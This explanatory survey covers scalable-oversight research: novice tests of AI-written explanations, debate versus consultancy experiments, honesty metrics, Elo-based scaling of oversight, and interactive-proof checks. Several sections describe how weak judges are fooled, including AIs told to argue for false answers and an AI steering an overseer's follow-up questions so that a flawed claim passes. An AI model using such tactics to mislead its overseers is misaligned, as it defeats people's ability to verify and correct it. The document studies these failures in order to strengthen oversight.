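To estimate an experiment's expected information gain (EIG), BoxingGym draws hidden numbers $\theta_{n,0}$, simulates a result $y_n$, and compares the result's probability under those numbers with its average probability under $M$ other draws. If the result is about equally likely whatever the hidden numbers are, the ratio is close to one and the experiment provides almost no information. The scientist's score is its regret, the gap between the EIG of its experiment and the highest EIG among 100 random experiments.

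The calculation uses the true form of the law, which the scientist may not know, so it rewards experiments that would help someone who already has the right equation and only needs its constants. A scientist still choosing between equations might sensibly run a different experiment and get a lower score.

### What the novice learned

Gandhi and colleagues tested six models as scientists: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and OpenThinker. The novice was always GPT-4o. They standardised each prediction error as

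$$\frac{\epsilon_i - \epsilon_{\mu_0}}{\sigma_0}$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the error of the prediction, $\epsilon_{\mu_0}$ is the error from guessing the world's average result $\mu_0$, and $\sigma_0$ measures how much results vary in that world. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is better than that. The best possible score differs between worlds, so −0.08 in one may be as good as −1.06 in another.

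These are the results with GPT-4o as the scientist, when it knew the subject, averaged over five runs:

| World | What to predict | Scientist before experiments | Scientist after ten | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | Number infected | 0.54 | −1.06 | −1.08 ± 0.01 |
| Peregrine falcons | Population | 1.95 | −0.57 | −0.65 ± 0.02 |
| Dugongs (sea cows) | Length at a given age | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.06 ± 0.04 |
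| Predators and prey | Populations | 0.38 | −0.31 | −0.01 ± 0.12 |
| Exam | Whether a student answers correctly | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0.12 ± 0.18 |
| Moral dilemmas | Which group a person would save | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.68 ± 0.13 |
| Delayed rewards | Money now or more later | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.79 ± 0.37 |
| Emotions | How a gambler seems to feel | 1.04 | 1.22 | 0.90 ± 0.58 |
| Mastectomy | Whether a patient survives | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.00 ± 0.41 |
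| Signal sources | Signal strength at a point | 0.30 | 0.59 | 4.75 ± 4.51 |

Gandhi and colleagues find that the novice generally does worse than the scientist after ten experiments, so the explanations lose some of what the scientist learned. They also find that larger models write more useful explanations than smaller ones.

The scientist's guesses before any experiments are arguably a better baseline. The scientist and novice are the same model here, so those guesses roughly indicate what the novice could have predicted without an explanation. Against this baseline, the explanations clearly helped in the infection, peregrine, and predator-prey worlds. In four other worlds, the novice's average error was higher than the baseline, although some of those differences could be chance. In the mastectomy world, GPT-4o's own predictions got worse as it experimented, and the novice that read its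 explanation did even worse.

### Adding a fitted statistical model

An explanation might work better if the scientist had a statistical model to describe. Gandhi and colleagues tested this with a system called Box's Apprentice. GPT-4o writes the model as a program, software fits it to the ten results, and GPT-4o then uses the fitted model to write its explanation.

This didn't reliably help. With the subject again known, the novice's average error fell in six of the eight worlds they tested, mostly by less than the margin of error. It rose in the two worlds where the plain explanations had worked best, from −1.08 to 0.58 for infections and from −0.65 to 0.97 for peregrines. Gandhi and colleagues found that the programs were often too simple. One sample program for the peregrines gives the logarithm of the population as a straight line over time, while the hidden law also has squared and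 cubed terms.

The published explanations for the exam world show another difficulty. The plain one lists nine of the answers the scientist saw and adds little except that some questions seem easier than others. The one from Box's Apprentice gives student 2 an ability of 0.544, question 1 a difficulty of −0.873, and the chance of a correct answer as 0.708. The formula in the sample program for this world is

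$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})}}$$

and these numbers give 0.80. The software may have averaged over many plausible abilities and difficulties, which would pull the probability towards one half. But the explanation omits the formula, and a novice who guessed it correctly would still get a different answer from the scientist's.

### Results with a newer model

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, tested a program using Claude Opus 4.7 on seven of the worlds. Like EvoSCM, the program runs the experiment for which its candidate models' predictions differ most. It also weights the models by how well they account for the data. In five worlds it predicted at least as well as a rebuilt Box's Apprentice that used the same language model, and in the other two it did about equally well. Both systems predicted delayed rewards almost perfectly, while GPT-4o had done worse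 than guessing the average.

Murphy left out the novice test because its results varied too much, so his study doesn't show whether Opus 4.7 also writes better explanations. The margins in the table above support his complaint. The novice's score for signal sources is almost uninformative because it comes from only five runs and has a margin of 4.51.

Murphy also found that the exam world may be too small to reveal its law. It has six students and six questions, and his agents saw only eight answers. Both agents' predictions got worse with more data, and his program mostly favoured a model in which every student has the same chance on every question. In a larger exam he built, with 16 students, 12 questions and 150 answers per round, the program picked the right model out of five. If ten answers can't reveal the law, a novice's poor predictions in the exam world don't necessarily mean the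 explanation was bad.

### Odeen: understanding a rule in an unknown language

Norelli (2023), in *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, had already used a similar test. He counts an explanation as understood when the person who receives it can predict things they have never experienced. His test world, Odeen, is based on the board game Zendo. It consists of rows of six positions, each of which is empty or holds a red or blue square, or a red or blue pyramid pointing up or down, so there are $7^6 = 117{,}649$ possible rows. A hidden rule, such as "at least one square at the right of a red pyramid", determines whether each row gets a green or red tag. There are about 25,000 rules.

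The learner starts with 1,438 rules written in symbols whose meanings it isn't given. In the main experiment, it has to work out those meanings from 1,000 tagged rows for each rule. It is then tested on 1,132 new rules. For each one, it gets 32 tagged rows and has to tag 1,176 others.

Norelli's system uses two neural networks. One proposes rules, and the other, the interpreter, tags rows according to a given rule. The system tries many proposed rules on the 32 known rows, keeps the one that fits best, and uses the interpreter to apply it to the new rows. He compared this system with two networks of similar design that predict the tags directly.

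| System | New rows tagged correctly | Tags match the hidden rule best | Written rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes a rule, then applies it | 98.0% | 77.7% | 73.7% |
| Predicts tags and also writes a rule | 90.5% | 22.5% | 3.5% |
| Only predicts tags | 89.8% | 15.6% | – |

The middle column is stricter than the first. A system succeeds only if its tags are closer to the hidden rule's tags than to those of any other rule in Odeen. Norelli introduced this test because a wrong rule can get nearly all the tags right. Suppose the hidden rule is "at most two red squares". Only 4,897 of the possible rows have three or more red squares, so an explanation that every row is tagged green would be right about 95.8% of the time.

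The second system tagged 90.5% of rows correctly, but its written rules were nearly always wrong. This was possible because its tags did not have to follow from its rules. In Norelli's own system, the tags come from the rule, so they test it directly. A BoxingGym novice falls between these two cases because it can base its predictions on the explanation, its own background knowledge, or both.

When Norelli gave the interpreter the correct rule, it tagged practically every row correctly, so the system's failures came mostly from not finding the rule. The interpreter could also handle badly written rules that a conventional program rejected, such as one with "pyramid blue" instead of "blue pyramid".

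Norelli also tried a stricter version that accepts a rule only if it fits all 32 rows. It never accepted a wrong rule, finding the correct one in 861 cases and answering "unknown" in the other 271. But Norelli had guaranteed that the 32 rows would rule out every rival rule in the language, and an overseer of real research has no such guarantee.

### How the novice test can go wrong

The novice test doesn't require anyone to know the law, because it only compares the novice's predictions with new results. An overseer could therefore in principle use it in a real laboratory.

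A novice can predict well from a false explanation. In BoxingGym's infection world, each healthy person faces the same risk no matter how many others are ill, and the expected share infected by time $t$ is $1-e^{-\theta t}$. Suppose there are 100 people, $\theta$ is 1, and the scientist writes: "People catch the disease from each other. About 39 are infected by time 0.5, 63 by time 1, 78 by time 1.5 and 86 by time 2." Asked about time 1.25, the novice takes the midpoint of 63 and 78 and answers 70.5. The true average is 71.3, so the explanation gets an excellent score. But its first sentence is false, and anyone who believed it might isolate the infected people, which would prevent no infections in this world. The novice didn't need that sentence to make the prediction, and BoxingGym has no experiment that would test it, because the scientist can choose only the time.

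A correct explanation can also score badly, because its score depends on how the novice interprets it. In the delayed-rewards world, a person treats a reward $R$ that arrives in $D$ days as worth $R/(1+kD)$ today. Suppose the scientist correctly writes that "the value falls hyperbolically with delay, at a rate of 0.02 per day", and the novice has to predict whether the person will take $50 now or $90 in 30 days. A novice who knows the formula calculates that the later reward is worth $90/1.6 = 56.25$ dollars today, and predicts that the person will wait. A novice who thinks the reward loses 2% of its remaining value each day gets $90\times 0.98^{30} \approx 49.09$ dollars, and predicts that the person will take the $50.

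People's scores varied widely in Norelli's results from a multiple-choice version of Odeen, where participants had to pick the sentence that fitted two rows. Guessing would score 20%. The average person scored 36.8%, the best scored 100%, and the language models of the time did no better than chance.

A builder can check whether bad predictions come from the explanation or the novice by giving some novices the hidden law itself, as Norelli did with his interpreter. If those novices still predict badly, the problem is with the novices.

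A novice may also ignore the explanation and rely on what it already knows. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines a related test in which a language model reads an explanation of how a text classifier works and then predicts the classifier's answers. On several datasets, the language model scored above 0.7 with no explanation, only a description of the task and the possible answers. In one comparison, two explanation methods both scored 0.712, although one linked the answer "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while the other listed only general academic words, such as "professor" and "faculty", as evidence against "dentist".

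Replacing the answers' names with labels such as "Class_0" created a new problem, because the best-scoring explanations then revealed only what each label stood for, not how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline. For BoxingGym, a useful baseline would be a novice who gets the raw results of the ten experiments and no explanation. If this novice predicts just as well as one given the explanation, the scientist's theory hasn't improved predictions beyond what the data alone allow.

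### Communities that trust poor theories

BoxingGym at least tests the novice on new cases. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) simulated what happens when scientists instead judge theories by the data they already have. They ran 2,301 simulations, each with 20 to 200 artificial scientists in a world where patches of regular structure lie in random noise. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network. The scientists run experiments, share data, and copy parts of each other's networks.

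A theory's perceived success is how well it fits the data its scientist has collected. Its actual success is how well it predicts a fresh sample from the part of the world it covers. The scientists see only perceived success, which stayed about the same as the worlds became more complex, while actual success fell. This gap appeared even when scientists didn't learn from each other, so copying didn't create it. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the paper describes one measure as an absolute error and the other as a percentage error.

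In some communities, the scientists strongly preferred to copy whichever theories looked best. This improved the worst quarter of theories (a correlation of 0.36 with actual success), harmed the best quarter (−0.57) and hardly changed the average. The scientists converged on similar theories and stopped exploring alternatives.

Louis and Dubova then had a program adjust the communities' settings to maximise perceived success. It chose strong copying and the largest networks available, which are best at memorising noise. Compared with communities given random settings, the resulting communities were at the 81st percentile for perceived success but only the 32nd for actual success.

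These simulated scientists build theories themselves instead of overseeing others who do. They never reject a theory outright, and they can't ask for a test on new data before copying one. An overseer who can ask for such a test can escape the trap. But an overseer who checks an AI's theory only against the AI's own data is in much the same position as the simulated scientists, and so is a laboratory that keeps whichever AI proposals look most successful.

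The harm to the best theories also matters less for oversight than for discovery, because an overseer's main job is to keep bad theories out. Copying apparent success did eliminate some of the worst theories, and Louis and Dubova suggest that it suits problems where avoiding failure matters more than finding the best answer. But it works only if the community can tell good theories from bad. With the largest networks, the scientists' choices of whom to copy had no significant relation to whose theories were actually good.

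## Debate and other aids for judges who do not know the answer

Nearly all the scores so far measure how well an AI proposes laws. The studies below measure how well an overseer, either a person or a weaker AI, can tell right answers from wrong ones. None of them involved discovering a law. The overseers judged answers to problems such as programming tasks, visual puzzles, school mathematics, and legal and medical questions. The visual puzzles are the closest to a toy universe, because solving one means inferring a rule from examples. But the solver can't run experiments, and the judge only has to decide whether a single answer is right.

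### Sandwiching

To test whether non-experts can supervise an AI, researchers need questions that the non-experts can't answer but someone else can. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed using questions that experts can answer. The AI is sandwiched in ability between the non-experts, who supervise it, and the experts, who check afterwards whether the supervision worked.

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer exam questions on many subjects (from MMLU) and questions about long passages (from QuALITY) while talking to a language model that was sometimes wrong. They did better than both people without the model and the model alone.

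Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and questioned whether the result showed successful oversight. On MMLU, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Longer conversations may have been about harder questions. But Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

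An invented example shows how well that strategy can work. Suppose each question has four options, a person knows 30% of the answers and guesses the others, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. The person alone scores 47.5%. Together they score

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.79$$

The person and the model together do better than either does alone, although nobody has checked anything the model said. The gain comes entirely from things the person knows and the model doesn't, so it shrinks as models learn more and would be zero for a law that no person knows.

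### People who trust the AI

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that people would know little about. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then questioned an AI that they knew was usually right. The AI had already answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of the AI's earlier answers.

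Half of the participants had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but it made people more accurate when the AI's original answer was wrong. In 72 conversations, a person got the right answer despite such a mistake. In 20 of them, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. That approach works only if the AI's mistakes are inconsistent, and a false theory can be consistent.

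The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and the freelancers knew only that it was right more often than not. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, so again neither group did better than they would have by accepting every answer. The list may have been too poor to help, because experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

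After people did their own research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even among those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 made mistakes on questions where online material also points the wrong way, which would mislead an unbiased reader too. The best comparison is with people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, but there were only ten of them. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who had seen the answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106.

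### Giving the judge a critic

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs defend opposite answers before a judge, in the hope that the one with the true answer can expose the other's errors. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. In many experiments, they made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. This makes debate look better, because a judge who hears both sides has an advantage over one who often hears only the wrong side. In *open* consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend.

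In earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but it helped much less when the judge could see everything. An overseer with the full record of an agent's experiments is more like the judge who could see everything.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested that case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). A strong model, the proposer, answers a problem. In their version of debate, a critic then says whether it agrees with the answer, and the two argue for two rounds. A weaker model decides whether the answer is right. They compare debate with open consultancy, where the proposer defends its answer alone.

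They used 976 programming problems, with solutions marked by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows several grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid.

Most of the proposers' answers were right, so a judge could score well by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a measure called macro-F1. The judge gets one score for recognising right answers and another for recognising wrong ones:

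$$F_{\text{right}} = \frac{2A}{2A+B+C}, \qquad F_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{2D}{2D+B+C}$$

$A$ is the number of right answers approved, $B$ the number of wrong answers approved, $C$ the number of right answers rejected, and $D$ the number of wrong answers rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 74 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves all 100 is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because $F_{\text{wrong}}$ is zero.

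The last two columns below give shares of all verdicts, with consultancy first and debate second.

| Proposer and critic → judge | Problems | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +0.140 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +0.140 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
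| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +0.157 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.014 (not significant) | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.002 (not significant) | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs, mostly because the judges approved fewer wrong answers. But across all five pairs, judges still approved between 22% and 47% of the wrong answers they saw debated. In the Opus pair, 47 of the 119 answers were wrong, and the judge approved 22 of those 47 after a debate.

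Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three pairs that debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether or not it saw the later speeches. One independent critique therefore does about as well as a full debate and takes less compute.

The gain from a critic also depends on how well the judge does without one. For the first pair in the table, giving the judge simpler instructions cut the gain from 0.140 to 0.073. Using a stronger judge as well cut it to 0.019, which could be due to chance. The gain shrank because the judge's score without a critic rose, while its score with one hardly changed.

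Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate, when it tended to summarise the arguments instead. The conclusion rests on five pairs, each of which met both conditions or neither, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more. Claude Opus also classified the transcripts, and nobody compared its labels with a person's.

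### How the judges went wrong

Judges who approved wrong answers to the puzzles nearly always did so by adopting the proposer's rule. In one case, the proposer described the answer as four blocks, each a copy or mirror image of the original grid. The judge confirmed that the answer fitted this description and approved it, without testing the rule on an example in the puzzle that contradicts it. The overseer of a proposed law could make the same mistake by checking that the forecasts follow from the law but not that the law fits the experiments.

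Some judges ignored good evidence. For the input 0, one program printed 4 instead of 1. The critic pointed to that input but misstated the program's output. The gpt-oss judge replied, incorrectly, that the program had a special rule for 0, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Critics and judges also invented faults in right answers. Critics objected to a right answer in 0.8–1.7% of the puzzle debates and 3.0–10.7% of the programming debates. In a typical false objection, a critic worked through a program by hand, skipped a line that updates a counter, and reported the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated its mistake. In another case, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because of a bug that the program already guards against.

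False objections may be more common in programming because they are harder to spot. A judge can check a made-up puzzle rule against several examples, but a judge that can't run a program may accept a plausible, mistaken account of what it does.

A faulty answer key can make judges look less accurate than they are. In an earlier trial on BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, judges seemed to approve 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty problems and tests. An automated review flagged 57% of the 1,140 problems, including one whose test required three files with the same name in the same place. A judge who approves a correct program that fails such a test is marked wrong, much as Chauhan's agents were when they found a conserved quantity missing from the answer key.

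### Rewarding truth over deception

A judge who simply believes a reliable AI will usually be right, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore measure how much an AI gains by telling the truth instead of lying. They have the AI argue for the true answer in one run and a false answer in another, and compare how far the judge believes it each time. The agent score difference, or ASD, is

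$$\text{ASD} = \ln p_{\text{true}} - \ln p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the AI argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the AI argues for that one. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything assigns 1 both times, so the ASD is zero.

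A positive ASD means that an agent scores higher by being honest than by lying, but the judge may still believe a lie. In the example, the judge thinks the false answer is more likely than not. Probabilities of 0.08 and 0.06 would give the same ASD, although the judge would then reject both answers.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues demonstrated the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used a version based on squared errors because the logarithm of zero is infinite. The AIs that GPT-4o mini judged included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and some of them had a calculator that the judge lacked.

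Debate favoured the truth most. Consultancy did worst, below even a judge with no help. A single one-sided argument that the judge could not question did less harm than consultancy, so talking to the consultant seems to have made the judge easier to mislead. The test is small, though, and the AIs lied because the researchers told them to. An AI that deceives for its own reasons might do it differently, or better.

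### Debate across a wide gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well oversight would work as the AI pulls further ahead of its overseer. They treat oversight as a game and give each player an Elo rating, as in chess. An overseer with rating $E_O$ beats an AI with rating $E_A$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_A-E_O)/400}}$$

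If the AI's rating is 400 points higher, the overseer wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

But the main results from Engels and colleagues are for a 400-point gap in general ability, not in skill at the oversight game. They take general ability from Chatbot Arena, which rates models by people's votes on their answers. At a 400-point gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of 11. They fit curves that convert general ability into skill at each game. The full curve is flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again when further ability no longer helps.

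In their debate game, two AIs argue for opposite answers over three rounds and a third AI judges. On questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. A large gap in general ability therefore produces a much smaller gap in performance at the game.

From these curves, Engels and colleagues estimate that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time at a 400-point gap. That is barely above chance, since a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates. Their three other oversight games have lower estimated success rates, 9.4–13.5%, but random play almost never wins those games. The estimate for debate also allows for a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger model, with the number of links chosen to give the best result.

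Recchia and colleagues doubt that the judges' improvement reflects better oversight. The questions did not get harder as the judges got stronger, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

### Accepting a claim only after bounded checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) proposes a way to limit how often an AI can fool an overseer, however persuasive the AI is. The overseer puts a claim through a series of checks. Each check must have a known upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes, whatever the AI replies. The overseer rejects the claim if it fails any check and accepts it only after it has passed enough of them.

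An old method for checking matrix multiplication shows where such a limit can come from. Suppose an AI claims that multiplying matrices $A$ and $B$ gives $C$. The overseer picks a list $x$ of random zeros and ones and compares $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$, which is much less work than multiplying $A$ by $B$. If $C$ has one wrong entry, in its third column, the results differ whenever the third number in $x$ is 1, which happens half the time. More errors never raise the chance of passing above one half. Five independent checks therefore pass a false claim with a probability of at most

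$$0.5^5 = 0.03125$$

or about 3%.

People also make mistakes when they carry out checks. If a correctly executed check passes a false claim with probability at most $q$, and the person executes it correctly with probability at least $c$, the limit becomes

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q)$$

This assumes the worst case, in which a false claim passes every check the person gets wrong. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, $c$ is just over 0.99, and the limit for five checks rises only slightly, to 3.3%. A true claim can also fail any of the five checks if the person checks carelessly or the AI replies poorly. If the AI replies adequately at least 99% of the time, a true claim passes all five at least 91% of the time. Zhang and colleagues assumed these reliabilities, and nobody has measured them in people.

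Many checks find a fault much less than half the time. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once, and breaks only one of them. Checking one requirement at random finds the fault 1% of the time. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, it takes more than 300 random checks to bring the chance of accepting the faulty schedule below 5%.

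The arithmetic also fails if the AI can influence what the overseer checks. Suppose a claim has two parts, one of them false, and the overseer tosses a coin before each of five checks to decide which part to examine. The false claim survives about 3% of the time. If she instead tosses the coin only once and then asks whatever follow-up questions the AI's replies suggest, an AI that knows where the error is can keep her attention on the sound part. Once the first check passes, the other four will too, so the false claim survives 50% of the time. Under either method, her notes on a surviving claim would show five passed checks.

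Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't require the checks to be independent, but the limit on a false claim's chance of passing each check has to hold whatever has happened earlier in the conversation. To ensure this, they mix fresh random checks with the follow-up questions at a rate the overseer sets in advance. If each check in the two-part example has an even chance of being random, a false claim passes it at most 75% of the time, even if the follow-up questions never find anything. Twelve such checks lower the limit to 3.2%, so allowing follow-up questions requires seven extra checks.

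They haven't yet tested this procedure. Their simulations use one language model to question another, but with open-ended questions instead of bounded checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to 198 graduate-level science questions, and accepted 67% of the answers that were right from the start and 15% of those that were wrong. When Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it 6–9% of the time. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer a sign that an answer was right.

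## Artificial networks of claims for comparing oversight methods

Those experiments all needed questions with known answers, so they were limited to problems that people or programs can already solve, and a method that works on those might fail on harder ones. Synthetic scalable oversight, proposed in 2026, replaces the questions with artificial networks of claims. Researchers generate a network, train very small AI agents to act inside it, and use the results to compare the rules that govern the agents. Each network is a toy universe without physics and can be as large as the researchers like. So far they have built one for mathematics and sketched several for debate.

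### What proofs about debate assume

Mathematical proofs can also cover problems that people can't solve. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove that a certain form of debate favours honesty however complex the question is. One AI, Alice, splits her claim into sub-claims and states which of them are true. A second AI, Bob, picks one at random, with higher odds for those that matter most. Alice then splits that one, and the process repeats until a sub-claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

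Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66, and Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one of those. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single error could change the outcome, and his chance may be as low as one in 50. Li and colleagues describe this sensitivity with a number $\rho$, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Over $d$ levels of splitting, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least

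$$\rho^{-d}$$

With $\rho=4$ and five levels, a single debate has a one in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim, so about 3,000 debates would catch it 95% of the time. Checking every sub-claim would take 9.5 billion judgments. With $\rho=50$ the method would need too many debates to be practical, so the rules make Alice lose if her argument is too sensitive. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that uses human judgment only for verdicts can do substantially better on such arguments.

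The guarantee therefore helps an honest Alice only if she can find an argument that doesn't depend on one or two sub-claims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced this condition, called stability, but leaves open when it holds in messy, informal settings. Stability is also easy to get wrong. Three of the researchers later found and fixed an error in an early version of their main theorem, caused by how it defined stability.

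Arguments for a scientific law may often be unstable. In LongChang, GPT-6 Astra ruled out colour-flipping by colliding two red balls. An argument that depends on that collision fails if the agent misread the result. Repeating the experiment would protect against a misreading, but not against a fault that every repetition shares.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes a different criticism of the theory. Work on debate usually assumes that the problem belongs to a class whose answers a debate can certify, but the paper argues that the study of oversight should centre on learning instead. Artificial networks involve learning, because the agents start out knowing nothing and train under the rules being compared.

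### The network of theorems

The first step is to choose what the nodes and links stand for. In the mathematical version, the nodes are statements, and every theorem has two nodes, one saying it is true and one saying it is false. A link from one statement to another has a number that measures how much proving the first would help an agent prove the second. The builders fix in advance which statements are true and hide this from the agents. They also mark some theorems as targets.

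Each agent has a private library, shares a public one, and can see only a limited number of theorems at a time. It can try to prove a statement, conjecture a new one, or estimate whether a statement is true. The simulator uses the links to work out what each attempt achieves, so no actual mathematics takes place.

The second step is to choose what kinds of network to generate, which the developers consider the most important and hardest part. The internet and academic citations form roughly scale-free networks, in which most nodes have few links and a few have many. The developers expect theorems to be similar, so they use the Barabási–Albert model. It adds nodes one at a time and links each new node to existing nodes with a probability proportional to how many links they already have. A theorem with 30 links is ten times as likely to gain the next one as a theorem with three.

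Real mathematics can help set the details of an artificial network, but the records are selective. Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, leaves out duplicate proofs, and nobody records useless theorems. An artificial network needs useless theorems, because without them a rule that rewards agents for proving anything at all would look competitive. The developers also suggest asking language models to list statements related to a problem, which costs more but gives a less biased sample.

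In the third step, the agents learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The neural networks that control them have fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, so the developers could complete dozens of training runs in minutes on eight graphics processors.

The speed makes the fourth step possible, an automatic search for better rules. Each rule is a neural network with fewer than 500 parameters. It keeps a few running numbers for every agent and public statement, updates them when agents send signals or prove something, and hands out rewards. The developers don't assign meanings to these numbers, but one might come to work like a bounty and another like a record of who deserves credit.

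An evolutionary search program tried about 4,000 rules. Agents trained under the best one proved targets faster than agents trained under any of three handwritten rules: one rewarded every agent when a target was proved, one used a prediction market, and one rewarded every proof. The developers don't yet know how the best rule works. Because it was selected from thousands of candidates for its performance on this task, part of its lead may come from peculiarities of the networks they generated.

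The result concerns teamwork more than oversight. A proof in this world either succeeds or fails, so an agent can't earn a reward by persuading anyone of a false theorem, as it could in a debate.

### A debate about the street lamp

The simplest proposed debate takes place on a factor graph, a network that records how plausible different combinations of claims are. Each factor covers one or more claims and gives a score to every combination of true and false for them. Multiplying the factors' scores gives the score for a combination covering all the claims, and dividing that by the total for all such combinations gives its probability. In this debate, the factors represent the judge's opinions.

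In an invented example based on the street lamp from the beginning, the debate is about claim T, and the judge starts out undecided. The judge considers each of the other claims 90% likely on its own, so each scores 9 if true and 1 if false.

| Claim | How the judge connects it to another claim |
|---|---|
| T: A timer turns the lamp on at 9:40 and at no other time | – |
| A: The lamp came on at 9:40 on 14 evenings in a row | If A is true and T is false, divide the score by 9 |
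| B: A neighbour saw this lamp come on at noon in a storm | B and T can't both be true |
| C: The neighbour was looking at a different lamp | C and B can't both be true |
| D: The neighbour has lived opposite this lamp for years | If C and D are both true, divide the score by 3 |

Two debaters who know the whole network take turns raising claims. The judge uses only those claims and the factors that connect them.

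Suppose they raise A and B. If T is true, B must be false, which scores 1, and A contributes $9+1=10$, so the product is $1 \times 10=10$. If T is false, A contributes $9/9+1=2$ and B contributes $9+1=10$, so the product is $2 \times 10=20$. The judge therefore gives the timer a probability of $10/(10+20)$, or 33%. The same method gives the other figures.

| Claims the judge has seen | Probability that a timer controls the lamp |
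|---|---|
| T | 50% |
| T, A | 83% |
| T, A, B | 33% |
| T, B, C | 34% |
| T, A, B, C | 72% |
| T, A, B, C, D | 63% |

If each debater can raise only one claim, the debater arguing against the timer should raise B and the other should raise C. The judge then ends at 34%. A judge who saw all five claims would say 63%, so the short debate gives the wrong answer by the network's own standard, even though neither debater lied or played badly.

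Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a similar problem in which debaters reveal facts to a judge. They proved that if the answer depends on no more facts than each debater can reveal, the debate reaches the truth. If it depends on even one more fact, the result can be as wrong as possible. They also suggested a warning sign: the outcome changes a lot when the debaters swap turns. That sign would not appear in the failure here, because the best play leads to 34% whichever debater goes first.

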